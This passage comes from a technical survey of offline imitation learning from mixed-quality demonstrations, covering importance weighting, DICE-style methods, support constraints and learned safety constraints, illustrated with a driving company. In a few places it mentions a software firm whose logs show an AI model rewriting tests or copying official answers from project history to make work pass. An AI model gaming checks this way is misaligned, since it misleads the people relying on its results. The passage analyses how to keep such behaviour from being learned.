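$$w(s,a)=\frac{d_T(s,a)}{d_{\text{all}}(s,a)}=\frac{c(s,a)}{1-c(s,a)},$$

where $c$ is the output of an ideal classifier trained with the trusted data as positives and all the data as negatives. For a task with $|S|$ states and $H$ steps, $N_T$ trusted runs and $N_U$ untrusted ones, they bound how far the learner falls short of the trusted demonstrator, up to constants and logarithms.

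| Training data | Bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|
| Trusted runs only | $\lvert S\rvert H^2/N_T$ |
| Everything, equally weighted | $(1-\rho)(V_T-V_U)+\lvert S\rvert H^2/(N_T+N_U)$ |
| Everything, with ISW-BC's weights | $\lvert S\rvert H^2/(N_T+N_U/\mu)$ |

Here $\rho$ is the trusted share of the data and $V_T-V_U$ is the performance gap between the trusted and untrusted demonstrators. Pooling leaves an error that more data can't remove. Weighting removes this error but divides the archive's effective size by $\mu$, which measures how rarely the archive contains what the trusted demonstrators do. Suppose the trusted drivers spend 1% of their time stopped at empty crossings and the archive's drivers spend 0.02%. Then $\mu$ is at least 50, so 5,000 archive drives are worth at most 100 trusted ones.

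The guarantee also depends on the discriminator generalising. Li and colleagues prove that if it only memorises, it gives zero weight to any example missing from the trusted set, so the archive contributes nothing.

The tests used four simulated robots, with one trusted run from a skilled policy for each, plus an archive of ten clean runs and five whose actions had been replaced with random ones. On average, ISW-BC reached 69% of the skilled policy's performance and DWBC 62%, against 38% for a clone of the trusted run and 35% for a clone of everything. When the archive was already mostly good, cloning everything reached 92%, almost as much as ISW-BC's 94%, while DWBC reached only 44%. So the value of weighting depends a lot on how bad the archive is, which a company with unlabelled logs may not know.

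Kim et al. (2022), in *DemoDICE*, match whole state-action distributions instead of weighting actions directly. In the notation used here, the method minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_T)+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_U),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term pulls the learner towards the trusted set. The second keeps it near the archive, where there is plenty of data, but it also pulls the learner towards whatever the archive's drivers usually do. According to *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2023), such a pull needs careful tuning when the data are poor. If $\alpha$ is too small the policy strays into unfamiliar situations, and if it is too large the policy behaves like the poor demonstrators.

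### What the weights do to a hundred drives

In the robot experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, the trusted demonstrations were also the most skilled, so demonstrations that looked trusted tended to be skilled too. For the driving company, a demonstration can be skilled without looking trusted.

Suppose 80% of the trusted drivers' moments look slow and lawful, 15% look skilled and lawful (even a hesitant driver sometimes merges well), and 5% look like a commuter speeding. The table gives the share of the total weight that each kind of archive drive would receive. The DWBC row assumes discriminator scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for the three kinds of drive. The DemoDICE row sets $\alpha=1$ and ignores the requirement that some real policy can produce the result.

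| Method | Skilled, unlawful | Skilled, lawful | Slow, lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| DWBC | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Exact likeness weights | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| DemoDICE | 23% | 23% | 54% |

Exact weights cut the unlawful share from 60% to 5%, but they also cut the skilled share from 80% to 20%. The drives the company most wants have less influence than they would under equal weights. A better discriminator wouldn't help, because exact weights by definition turn the archive's mix into the trusted set's mix. The bounds above have the same limitation, because they measure how far the learner falls short of the *trusted* demonstrator. A car with zero shortfall would hesitate at junctions just as the ten drivers do.

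Both methods also let violations through. DWBC's smallest weight is 1.1, so the 60 unlawful drives still have quite a lot of influence because there are so many of them. DemoDICE keeps more of the skilled, lawful driving, but its second term also brings back the speeding.

*Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) argues that likeness weights throw away many high-quality demonstrations because they lie outside the expert's distribution. Yue, Liu and colleagues make a similar complaint in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, and select behaviour by the states it leads to. This would keep an unfamiliar manoeuvre that ends somewhere a trusted driver might be, but it might also keep the driving of a commuter who speeds all the way to a stop line and then waits there lawfully.

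Seo and colleagues measured how much performance a policy loses when it is trained to resemble trusted demonstrations that are safe but slow. On 21 simulated tasks, a version of DemoDICE trained to resemble both the high-performing runs and the safe ones stayed within the safety limit on 18, but its average score was 0.27. A policy cloned from the high-performing runs scored 0.46 but stayed within the limit on only 3. Their method, which uses the safe runs to limit where the policy may go but not how often it goes there, scored 0.37 and stayed within the limit on 17.

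The company could instead hide the drivers' style from the discriminator by giving it only their speed relative to the limit, the state of the signals and their distance to other cars. If the discriminator then couldn't tell the two lawful groups apart, each would get half the weight. This is an improvement, but somebody has to decide which features count as conduct, and distance to other cars is arguably both conduct and skill. The company would also lose the commuters' examples of merging wherever they merge while speeding.

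### Labels for confidence and labels for what to avoid

A reviewer could supply some of the missing information by scoring a small part of the archive. The 2019 method 2IWIL uses *confidence scores*, where the score $r(x)$ is the probability that a situation-action pair $x$ belongs to good behaviour. It trains a classifier to predict scores for the unlabelled examples, then uses the scores as weights in *generative adversarial imitation learning*, in which the learner practises the task and earns reward for behaviour that a discriminator can't distinguish from the demonstrations. Unlike the weighting methods above, 2IWIL requires a simulator or a safe place to practise.

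A reviewer can base confidence scores on legality alone, giving 0.9 to a skilled, lawful merge that looks nothing like the way the slow, trusted drivers merge. But Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *PN-GAIL* that 2IWIL's discriminator in effect multiplies an example's confidence by its frequency, so common bad behaviour can outweigh rare good behaviour.

Suppose that at one junction the archive contains five instances of speeding through for every instance of slowing down, and that each instance of speeding has a confidence of 0.2 and each instance of slowing down 0.8. Speeding then has a total weight of 1.0 and slowing down 0.8. If the learner currently does each half the time, the ideal 2IWIL discriminator gives speeding a reward of 0.75 and slowing down 0.64, so the learner moves towards speeding.

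PN-GAIL also counts each example as evidence *against* the behaviour, with weight $1-r(x)$. The discriminator $D$ is trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[r\log(1-D)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[(1-r)\log D\big],$$

where $\pi$ stands for the learner's behaviour and $p$ for the demonstrations, and the learner's reward is $-\log D$. At the same junction, speeding now earns 0.13 and slowing down 0.22. Each extra instance of speeding adds four times as much evidence against it as for it. Liu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on six control tasks. The values now come mostly from the reviewer, so a reviewer who thinks smooth speeding deserves 0.6 would undo the correction.

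It may be easier to collect bad examples than good ones. Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE*, mention recordings from crashed cars and toxic replies that chatbot users have reported. Their method needs a few examples of what to avoid, and an unlabelled archive. One might try training a policy to be as different as possible from the bad examples, but the difference has no upper limit, so the optimisation can run off to infinity. SafeDICE uses subtraction instead. If a share $\alpha$ of the archive is bad, then

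$$d_U=(1-\alpha)\,d_{\text{good}}+\alpha\,d_{\text{bad}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d_{\text{good}}=\frac{d_U-\alpha\,d_{\text{bad}}}{1-\alpha},$$

and the learner imitates $d_{\text{good}}$. For the hundred drives, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and subtraction leaves the 40 lawful drives, half of them skilled. This is much better than likeness weighting, because the method never uses the slow drivers as its model.

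The learner has to estimate $\alpha$, which Jang and colleagues do by finding the behaviour with the smallest ratio $d_U/d_{\text{bad}}$. Suppose that driving at 90 in a 50 zone makes up 10% of the labelled bad moments and 6% of the archive. If no lawful driver ever does it, all of that 6% comes from bad drives, so $\alpha$ is 0.06/0.10, or 0.6. The estimate is accurate if bad drivers do at least one thing that good drivers almost never do.

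On three control tasks, Jang and colleagues built the archive from two highly skilled policies, one of which ignored the safety limit. SafeDICE reduced violations there without hurting performance. On a button-pressing task, the safe policy performed poorly, and so did SafeDICE. So SafeDICE recovers the acceptable demonstrators' skill but can't transfer any from the violators. Later methods such as *SafeMIL* (2025) and *OSIL* (2026) also start from a small set of bad runs.

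Subtraction misses any kind of violation that the labelled examples leave out. If the company's bad examples are all of speeding, a driver who tailgates at a legal speed stays in the archive as a good driver. Similarly, if the software firm labelled only transcripts where the model rewrote a test, the transcripts where it looked up the official answer would remain.

### Learning how the world responds

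Even a reckless driver's log contains accurate information about braking distances. A learner could use the archive to predict what happens after each action, without copying anyone in it, and use the trusted set to decide which outcomes to aim for.

A *world model* predicts the next state from the current state and action. MILO (Chang et al., 2021) trains one on the archive, then trains the policy inside it to match the trusted set's state-action distribution. The model's predictions are unreliable where the archive has little data, so MILO penalises the policy for going there. *Discriminator-Guided Model-Based Offline Imitation Learning* (2022) uses a discriminator to assess whether the model's predicted steps are realistic. An extension adds a second discriminator, trained by positive-unlabelled learning, to assess whether the steps are good.

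Ghosh and colleagues get a similar benefit without an explicit model. Their method, ROIDA, converts the discriminator's output into a reward,

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\log\frac{d(s,a)}{1-d(s,a)},$$

which runs from about −2.2 for moments that look untrusted to 2.2 for moments that look trusted. The learner copies archive examples with a high enough reward. It also uses the whole archive to learn a long-run value for each action, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Suppose that the car has drifted half a metre towards the verge, where no trusted driver has been. If the archive contains drivers who steered gently back to the middle of the lane, where trusted drivers spend their time, then steering back gets a high value.

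The most informative ROIDA experiments used archives with no added expert runs. In one, a simulated hand had to pick up a ball and move it, and the training data contained 50 trusted runs and 1,000 low-quality ones. Cloning the trusted runs scored 33.0, DWBC 35.1 and ROIDA 59.7. When the hand had to hammer a nail, the three methods scored 73.3, 81.8 and 118.3 respectively. This is fairly good evidence that poor demonstrators can teach a learner how to reach good outcomes. ROIDA was the best method in 21 of 24 settings, and its lead tended to be smaller when the archive contained more good runs.

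Other methods label the archive more crudely. Ghosh and colleagues describe one that gives a reward of 1 to trusted examples and 0 to everything else. This can work if the archive contains nothing good, but otherwise the same driving earns 1 in the trusted examples and 0 in the archive. UDS, another method they discuss, starts with data whose rewards are known and adds unlabelled data with a reward of zero.

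The archive's values can still influence the car through the situations the archive covers. If the commuters always speed up to merge, the archive doesn't show what happens when a car keeps to the limit and waits for a longer gap. To guard against errors in its model, a method like MILO then penalises waiting because it is unfamiliar. Suppose that the trusted aim gives waiting a value of 1.0 and speeding up a value of 0.4, and that the penalty for unfamiliarity is 0.8. Waiting drops to 0.2, so the car speeds up as the commuters did, even though the trusted aim favours waiting.

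The archive may also mislead the learner about consequences. A commuter might cut in only after making eye contact with another driver, but the log doesn't record eye contact. The model would then learn that other drivers make room, and the car would cut in front of people who haven't seen it.

The reward has its own problems. ROIDA's reward measures likeness to the trusted set, so if the trusted drivers are slow, it rewards the car for being slow. A reward learned from a few examples also has to extrapolate. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose learning the reward separately from the policy, so that people can inspect and correct it before any agent uses it. They note that without bad examples, regions no expert has visited are only implicitly negative. This would be a problem for the software firm, because its archive accurately shows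 how to make a test pass by editing it, and a reward trained on a few dozen honest transcripts of easy problems may never have scored such an edit. The learner would then know how to cheat, and the reward would have to extrapolate correctly to discourage it.

### Reusable skills

A learner can copy short pieces of driving, a middle option between copying whole drives and learning only the physics. Matching the speed of the next lane, braking smoothly to a stop and pulling into a gap are useful skills for both lawful and unlawful drivers. If the learner can extract such skills from all demonstrators, it needs the trusted set only to learn when to use each one.

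SPiRL, a 2020 method by Pertsch, Lee and Lim, cuts unlabelled experience into short sequences of actions and compresses each into a code $z$. It also learns a *skill prior* $p(z\mid s)$, which is the probability that a demonstrator would use skill $z$ in situation $s$. On a new task, the policy chooses skills instead of single actions, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,z_t)-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(z\mid s_t)\,\|\,p(z\mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

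The second term keeps the policy close to what demonstrators usually do, so the policy doesn't waste time on pointless movements. The trusted criterion enters through the reward $r$. The company could use a reward that penalizes violations, or one learned from the ten drivers.

The demonstrators' values can also easily get in through the prior, because it reflects how often people choose each skill as well as what they can do. The best policy is proportional to $p(z\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,z)/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the long-run value of the skill. Suppose that at a tight gap the prior gives 90% to accelerating past the limit and 10% to waiting. For the car to wait nine times in ten, the value of waiting has to exceed the value of accelerating by $\alpha\ln 81$, or about $4.4\alpha$. If the prior gave both skills equal probability, half that difference would be enough. So if the trusted reward is weak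 or noisy, the car could easily keep accelerating past the limit as the commuters do.

SAFER, a method from 2022, is designed to correct the prior itself. It learns from offline data that includes both safe and unsafe behaviour, and uses the contrast to make unsafe skills less likely. This partly separates what the demonstrators can do from what they choose to do, but somebody again has to identify the unsafe examples.

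The length of a skill also matters. If every merge in the archive happens at 65 km/h, the learner may store that speed as part of the merge and have no lawful version to choose. Shorter skills make the speed easier to separate, but they capture less of the competence, because much of a commuter's ability to merge lies in how they combine the pieces. Some violations also arise only when skills are combined. A filter that checks skills one at a time would approve both reading a project's history and writing a patch, even if the model copied the official answer from the history into the patch.

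## Taking aims from skilled demonstrators and limits from careful ones

The ten lawful drivers are usually slow, but occasionally one merges well or keeps up with traffic. A method that copies how often they take each action will usually drive slowly too. The company could instead treat the lawful drivers' logs as a record of what a lawful driver may do, and use the commuters' logs to choose among those actions. Seo and colleagues designed DexDICE to do this.

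Let $d_S$ be the state-action distribution of the skilled source and $d_T$ that of the trusted set. The *support* of a distribution is the set of situation-action pairs that it contains at all, however rarely. DexDICE looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\min_\pi\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{supp}(d_\pi)\subseteq\mathrm{supp}(d_T).$$

The car should imitate the commuters as closely as it can while using only situation-action pairs that occur in the lawful drivers' logs. It isn't rewarded for resembling the lawful drivers beyond that.

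### One decision, worked through

Suppose each driver makes a single choice between an illegal shortcut, a fast lawful lane and a slow lane.

| | Shortcut | Fast lawful lane | Slow lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled drivers | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Careful drivers | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Policy under the support constraint | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Policy that matches both groups equally | 0 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

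The support constraint removes the shortcut and rescales the skilled drivers' other two probabilities to sum to 1. Matching both groups instead means minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_S)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_T)$. The solution is proportional to the square root of the product of the two groups' probabilities, which is $\sqrt{0.2\times0.1}\approx0.14$ for the fast lane and $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9}=0.30$ for the slow one. Both policies avoid the shortcut, but the policy that matches both groups takes the slow lane about twice as often as the other policy does, only because the careful drivers prefer it.

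The support constraint is more sensitive to rare lapses, however. If the careful drivers took the shortcut once in a thousand trips, it would be in their support, and the constrained policy would take it 70% of the time, compared with about 6% for the matching policy. A working version of the method therefore needs some way to ignore such lapses.

### From logs to a policy

DexDICE never practises the task, so it relies on the unlabelled archive, which includes both sets of demonstrations, to learn where each action leads. It produces a policy in four steps.

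**Two discriminators.** One discriminator learns to tell careful demonstrations from the archive, and the other learns to tell skilled demonstrations from the archive. As with ISW-BC's weights, each output converts into a ratio of frequencies, here between the demonstrations and the archive. This gives two scores,

$$r_T=\frac{d_T}{d_U}\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_S=\frac{d_S}{d_U}.$$

The company wants to compare careful driving with unsafe driving, but it has no labelled unsafe examples. Seo and colleagues show that if the archive is a mixture of the two, comparing careful driving with the archive ranks the pairs in the same order as comparing it with unsafe driving. The method therefore needs a cut-off, but not the share of the archive that is safe.

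The user sets the threshold $\tau$ by choosing a false-rejection rate $\kappa$, the share of careful driving that the method may wrongly treat as forbidden. The threshold is the score at which the careful examples, counted from the lowest score up, reach this share. Suppose the archive's drivers take the shortcut, the fast lane and the slow lane with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the careful drivers take the shortcut 0.1% of the time. The scores $r_T$ are then about 0.002, 0.5 and 3. With $\kappa=1\%$, the shortcut makes up too little of the careful driving to reach the required share, so the threshold rises to the fast lane's score and excludes the shortcut. With $\kappa=20\%$, it rises to the slow lane's score and excludes the fast lane as well. If the careful drivers took the shortcut 2% of the time, a $\kappa$ of 1% would allow it. A higher $\kappa$ lets the method ignore more lapses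 by the careful drivers, but it may also discard rare good driving.

**Weights from the dual problem.** The method next works out how much weight each archive example should get. The weighted examples have to describe something a policy could really do, since a car can't spend time in a lane without first entering it. Seo and colleagues handle this requirement and the support constraint with *Lagrange multipliers*, which are adjustable prices for breaking a constraint. There is one multiplier $\nu(s)$ for each situation and one, $\lambda$, for the support. An archive example that leads from $s$ to $s'$ gets the weight $w=e^{A-1}$, where

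$$A(s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s)+\log r_S(s,a)+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[r_T(s,a)\ge\tau].$$

The term $\log r_S$ favours what the commuters typically do. The last term adds $\lambda$ to pairs above the threshold. The first two terms work like a long-run value, and favour actions that lead to situations where skilled, permitted driving can continue. The method finds the multipliers by minimising

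$$\mathbb{E}_{U}\big[e^{A-1}\big]+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s_0)\big]-\lambda,$$

where $s_0$ is a starting situation. This is an ordinary minimisation over logged data. With $\lambda=5$, a permitted example gets about 148 times the weight of an otherwise identical forbidden one.

**Weighted cloning.** Finally, the method clones the archive with these weights. In the one-decision example, the ideal weights are 0 for the shortcut, 3.3 for the fast lane and 1.1 for the slow lane, which change the archive's mix to 0, 0.67 and 0.33. The car can learn from all the lawful fast-lane driving in the archive, including unlabelled drives.

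### The guarantee, and why the trained policy falls outside it

Seo and colleagues prove a theorem about an ideal policy that keeps strictly to the estimated support. Call everything that appears in the archive but never in careful driving the unsafe region. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the ideal policy never enters it, provided that

$$\kappa>\kappa_0+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

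where $n$ is the number of careful examples that set the threshold, and $\kappa_0$ is the share of careful driving that even an ideal discriminator would score low.

The proof uses the fact that careful drivers never produce a pair in the unsafe region, so an ideal discriminator outputs exactly zero for any such pair. If the trained discriminator's error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, it outputs at most $\varepsilon$ there, and any threshold above $\varepsilon$ rejects the whole region. The condition on $\kappa$ ensures that the threshold is above $\varepsilon$.

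The theorem assumes that everything the careful drivers did was safe and that the examples used to set the threshold are independent. It also assumes that the discriminator's error is everywhere less than half the score of ordinary careful driving, and that the policy stays within what the archive covers.

Some of these are hard to meet. For 95% confidence with $\kappa=1\%$, the setting in the simulated tests, the formula requires more than 18,400 independent examples even if $\kappa_0$ is zero. With ten demonstrations, each would have to last over 1,840 steps, and consecutive steps of one drive are far from independent. The benchmark also counts a run as safe if its total cost stays below a limit of 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task, so its "safe" runs can contain violations.

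The trained policy also falls outside the theorem for a more basic reason. It chooses actions from a bell curve around a preferred value, which gives every steering angle some probability, including the forbidden ones. On six simulated tasks, an average of 14.88% of the policy's steps were outside the estimated support, and on one task 38% were. Seo and colleagues then added a filter that adjusts each proposed action until its score passes the threshold. The filter cut the average to 0.88%. It also lowered the performance score from 0.650 to 0.623 and the safety cost from 0.450 to 0.357. It can't remove the problem completely, because the car may reach a situation where no action is in the support.

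### What the experiments found

The main test covered 38 simulated tasks, with ten demonstrations from each source and the same $\kappa$ throughout. DexDICE met the safety limit on 31 tasks, and on 19 of those it performed best among the methods that met the limit, counting ties. The version of DemoDICE that matches both groups' distributions met the limit on 32 tasks but was the best safe method on only 9. The support constraint therefore led to better performance than matching, as the one-decision example would suggest, but didn't make policies safer.

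Seo and colleagues isolated the cause in a smaller experiment. They built a grid with unsafe zones between the start and the goal, small enough to solve both problems exactly, and varied the quality of the demonstrations. As the careful demonstrators got worse at the task, so did the policy that matched their distribution, while the support-constrained policy kept a high return and a low cost.

Results depend heavily on how well the method estimates the support. On one navigation task, where the safety cost limit is 1, DexDICE had a cost of 0.27 with its own discriminator and between 2.8 and 4.8 with four standard techniques for detecting unfamiliar data. But its performance score was also much lower with the discriminator, at 0.27 compared with at least 0.64 with the other techniques.

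In the robot trial, DexDICE reached the goal in all ten attempts with no safety violations. It took 16.9 seconds on average, while a policy cloned from the careful runs took 36.0. DemoDICE came close, averaging 15.9 seconds with violations in 0.69% of its time steps, but it timed out twice after overly cautious detours. This is an encouraging result from twenty labelled runs and 94 unlabelled ones, but it comes from one operator and one arena, and ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%.

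DexDICE performed poorly with only two careful demonstrations, which were too few to estimate the support. It also failed when at most 5% of the skilled demonstrations were safe, which left the two groups with almost nothing in common. It was more robust to mistakes in the careful set. When Seo and colleagues replaced some of the 200 careful demonstrations for one task with unsafe ones, the policy stayed fairly safe and skilled under moderate corruption.

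### What the two groups must have in common

The failures occur because the method requires at least one policy that can do the task using only pairs that occur in both groups' demonstrations. This *overlap condition* doesn't require any single drive to be both skilled and lawful. One careful driver might approach a junction briskly and hesitate there, while another approaches slowly and pulls out well. The car can combine the brisk approach with the good pull-out if the commuters also do both.

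If the careful drivers' behavior doesn't overlap with the commuters', every permitted policy is infinitely far from the commuters by the KL measure, so the problem has no useful solution. Other distance measures still give an answer, but it amounts to imitating only the careful drivers. At the other extreme, if the careful drivers have done everything at least once, the constraint rules nothing out.

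On a real road, no two drivers are in exactly the same situation, so overlap depends on what the discriminator treats as similar. Suppose a commuter pulls into a 20-metre gap at 48 km/h, and the closest example from a careful driver is a 30-metre gap at 45 km/h. A discriminator that generalises broadly will allow the merge, and a strict one will forbid it. The formula doesn't determine which is right. If no careful driver has attempted anything like a tight merge, the car can't learn it from the commuters, even if it's lawful. Some of the commuters' skill may also consist in breaking the rules, and no number of careful demonstrations would include that skill.

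This form of constraint also causes trouble when the same action can be right in one case and wrong in another. In the software firm's honest transcripts, the model sometimes reads a project's history to understand the code, so reading the history is in the support. The constraint would then also permit reading it to find the official answer, unless the recorded situation differs between the two cases.

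The separation does help when rules change. If a city lowers its speed limits, the company needs new careful demonstrations, or new labels for the old ones, but it can keep using the commuters' logs.

### Practising with two guides

Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Safe CoR*, also use one skilled and one careful demonstrator, but their learner practises the task and receives a reward and a safety cost as it goes. The demonstrations guide this practice. For each situation $s$, the method computes how close the learner is to the skilled demonstrations compared with the careful ones:

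$$\mathrm{CoR}(s)=\frac{(1+\Delta_S/\alpha)^{-(\alpha+1)/2}}{(1+\Delta_S/\alpha)^{-(\alpha+1)/2}+(1+\Delta_T/\alpha)^{-(\alpha+1)/2}},$$

where $\Delta_S$ and $\Delta_T$ are the root-mean-square distances from $s$ to the two groups' situations and $\alpha$, which sets the sensitivity, is 3 in the experiments. If the distances are 1 and 4, the value is about 0.75. The method adds a tenth of this value to the reward and a hundredth of it to the safety cost. Approaching the skilled driver therefore earns a bonus but also uses up some of the safety budget.

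In a driving simulator, the skilled demonstrator reached the destination 97% of the time, with an average of 25.6 violations per episode. The careful one reached it 62% of the time, with 9.1 violations. OffTRC, an existing method for safe reinforcement learning, had a 94% success rate and 23.3 violations. Adding Safe CoR cut the violations to 8.9, with a 93% success rate. This is close to what the driving company wants, because the learner succeeds almost as often as the skilled demonstrator and commits about as few violations as the careful one.

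The gains varied with the underlying method. Adding Safe CoR to CPO cut violations only from 16.0 to 13.7, and adding it to SDAC lowered success from 17% to 2%. On a real wheeled robot, Safe CoR reduced CPO's violations from 19.3 to zero and nearly doubled its reward. OffTRC had no violations on the robot even without Safe CoR, so there was little to improve.

Kwon and colleagues also tested the two additions separately on a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 25. Adding the term only to the reward gave a reward of 21.8 but a cost of 27.2. Adding it to both the reward and the cost gave a reward of 19.3 and a cost of 21.7, so the extra penalty for imitating the skilled demonstrator brought the cost under the limit but lowered the reward.

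However, the agent still commits many violations while it practices. On the same navigation task, SDAC committed about 33,000 during training, and Safe CoR only reduced this to about 25,000. That is acceptable in a simulator but not on a public road. The method also needs a working measure of safety cost, so someone must already have written down the rule that the careful demonstrator follows.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, do without a safety cost but keep the practice and the reward. Their method maximises the reward while keeping the policy within a set distance of rule-abiding demonstrations, which they assume are nearly as good as the rules allow. If the demonstrations came from the ten slow drivers, the distance limit would hold the car back as distribution matching would.

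### Inferring the rule

The methods above either need a written rule or work without identifying it. *Inverse constraint learning* tries to infer the rule from behaviour. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the aim as finding the constraint that an expert satisfies while maximising a known reward. For example, if a careful driver wants to arrive quickly but still waits at an empty crossing, there is probably a rule against driving on.

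*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turned this reasoning into an algorithm. Given safe demonstrations, the cost the demonstrator was minimising and the physics of the task, it samples other, lower-cost routes. Since the demonstrator didn't take them, each must break the rule somewhere. It then looks for a set of forbidden situations that includes at least one from every lower-cost route and none from the demonstrated ones.

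Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat the problem as a game between a policy and a constraint. Write $J(\pi,f)$ for the total of $f$ that a policy collects on average. The policy maximises the known reward without breaking the current constraint more than the expert does. The constraint then changes to the one that best separates the policy from the expert,

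$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c}\ J(\pi,c)-J(\pi_T,c),$$

and the two steps repeat. Suppose the reward is time saved. In the first round the car drives through a red light, and since no careful driver does this, the constraint forbids it. In the next round the car avoids the light by cutting across a petrol station, and the constraint forbids that too.

A constraint learned from one task tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do, so it would generalise badly to a new destination. Kim and colleagues therefore use demonstrations of several tasks that share the same constraint. If one of the tasks is to get fuel, the driver will enter a petrol station, and the learner can no longer conclude that entering it is against the rules.

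More tasks help less if the careful drivers share a fault. If all ten hesitate at green lights wherever they are going, a learner given their goal of saving time can still infer a rule against starting promptly. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem of mistaking clumsiness for preference. Kim and colleagues prove that, even with imperfect experts, the learned policy earns at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true constraint hardly any more. But a car that only matches the slow drivers' progress still meets the reward condition.

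Recovering the exact rule takes much more data. Kim and colleagues give a sufficient condition that uses as many distinct experts as there are situation-action pairs, each of whom would do better without the constraint. Meeting this condition on a toy road with 100 situations and 5 actions would take 500 experts. Kim and colleagues regard exact recovery as the wrong goal for realistic problems, since a learner can behave safely without it. Seo and colleagues likewise avoid inferring costs because many costs fit the same demonstrations.

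Their experiments compared DexDICE with ICSDICE, a method that infers a constraint from logged data and had access to the true rewards and to safe demonstrations. ICSDICE had the highest average performance among the related methods they compared, but it broke the safety limit on 22 of the 38 tasks, whereas DexDICE broke it on 7. ICSDICE assumes that the safe demonstrators did as well as the constraint allowed. Most of them didn't, which could explain some of the violations.

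### Limits without known rewards

The driving company doesn't know exactly what each careful driver wanted. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, present CoCoRL, a method that doesn't need to know. It describes each policy by its average totals of certain features, such as time spent close behind another car, and assumes that every safety rule sets a limit on some weighted sum of these totals. If two policies are within such a limit, any mixture of them is too. CoCoRL therefore treats as safe every policy whose totals $\mathbf f(\pi)$ are a weighted average of the demonstrators':

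$$\mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1.$$

It then maximises a new reward within this set. The company could use a reward based on what the commuters pursue.

Suppose one careful driver spends 2 seconds of a trip close behind another car and 8 seconds near the verge, and a second driver spends 8 and 2. The safe set includes a policy with 5 seconds of each but not one with 3 seconds of each, although the latter is surely better, because nothing in the data shows that less of either is safer. Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in the set is safe if the demonstrations are, and that no larger set could be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. The proof doesn't require skilled demonstrations, but the set will grow to contain the best safe policy only if the demonstrations are close to optimal for varied aims.

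Lindner and colleagues also show why adding a penalty to the reward may not be enough. Some limits are budgets, such as a rule that a car may use a lane on at most half its trips, and the best policy may then have to randomise. Without constraints, some policy that never randomises is always optimal, so a learner with only a reward may choose such a policy and break the budget. Sometimes no single penalty gives the right behaviour for two different aims. In their driving simulator, policies learned by inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and failed to keep safe distances when these conflicted with the reward.

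The driving experiments used a four-way junction. CoCoRL produced safe policies throughout, and with around 200 demonstrations they also performed well. When its optimiser found no policy in the safe set, it used a default controller that kept the car stationary before the junction, which was safe but made no progress.

CoCoRL's comparison with imitation is particularly relevant to DexDICE. The researchers gave an idealised imitator perfect copies of the demonstrators' policies and let it pick the best one for each new reward. On familiar tasks in the same traffic, the imitator did better than CoCoRL. But when the demonstrations contained only left and right turns and the car had to go straight on, the imitator did much worse. When the other drivers changed from defensive to aggressive, some of the copied policies became unsafe. CoCoRL remained safe because it kept the limits on the feature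 totals and worked out a new policy for the changed traffic.

Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL can only replay mixtures of past expert behaviour, and so may do badly on new tasks. This is true if the features record every situation and action separately. With broader features, such as speed and distance to other cars, a new route can have the same totals as an old one, and CoCoRL can use it. How far the method generalises therefore depends on the features, which somebody has to choose in advance.

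### When the road is new

Suppose the company's car comes to a kind of junction that none of the ten careful drivers has crossed. An ideal support constraint would permit no action there. In practice, the discriminator still gives a score based on whatever the junction resembles, and the car follows that score with no evidence that it is right. An inferred rule like "stop at red lights" would still apply.

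But an inferred rule can be wrong where nobody has tested it. If all ten drivers drove only in 50 km/h zones, their logs fit both "never exceed 50" and "never exceed the posted limit". The first rule would make the car obstruct traffic on a motorway and let it speed in a 30 zone. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations can't be used to distinguish between two constraints that differ only in situations the expert never visits.

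Staying where careful drivers have been is therefore the better choice when the car will face roads much like those in the logs and the company can't name the features that matter. This approach requires fewer assumptions about the drivers' aims and doesn't treat their hesitation as a rule. It also provides a warning, since a low score for every available action suggests that the car is in an unfamiliar situation and should slow down or hand over control. Inferring a rule is more useful if destinations and traffic will change a lot, but only if the features can express the rule and the demonstrations are varied enough to rule out wrong rules.

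Familiar-looking situations can also become dangerous. Following at 20 metres may be safe among the defensive drivers in the logs but risky among aggressive ones. A support constraint would still allow it unless the recorded situation included how other people drive. CoCoRL's limits transferred in a similar test, but they applied to outcomes such as crashes and distance, which still mattered in the new traffic.

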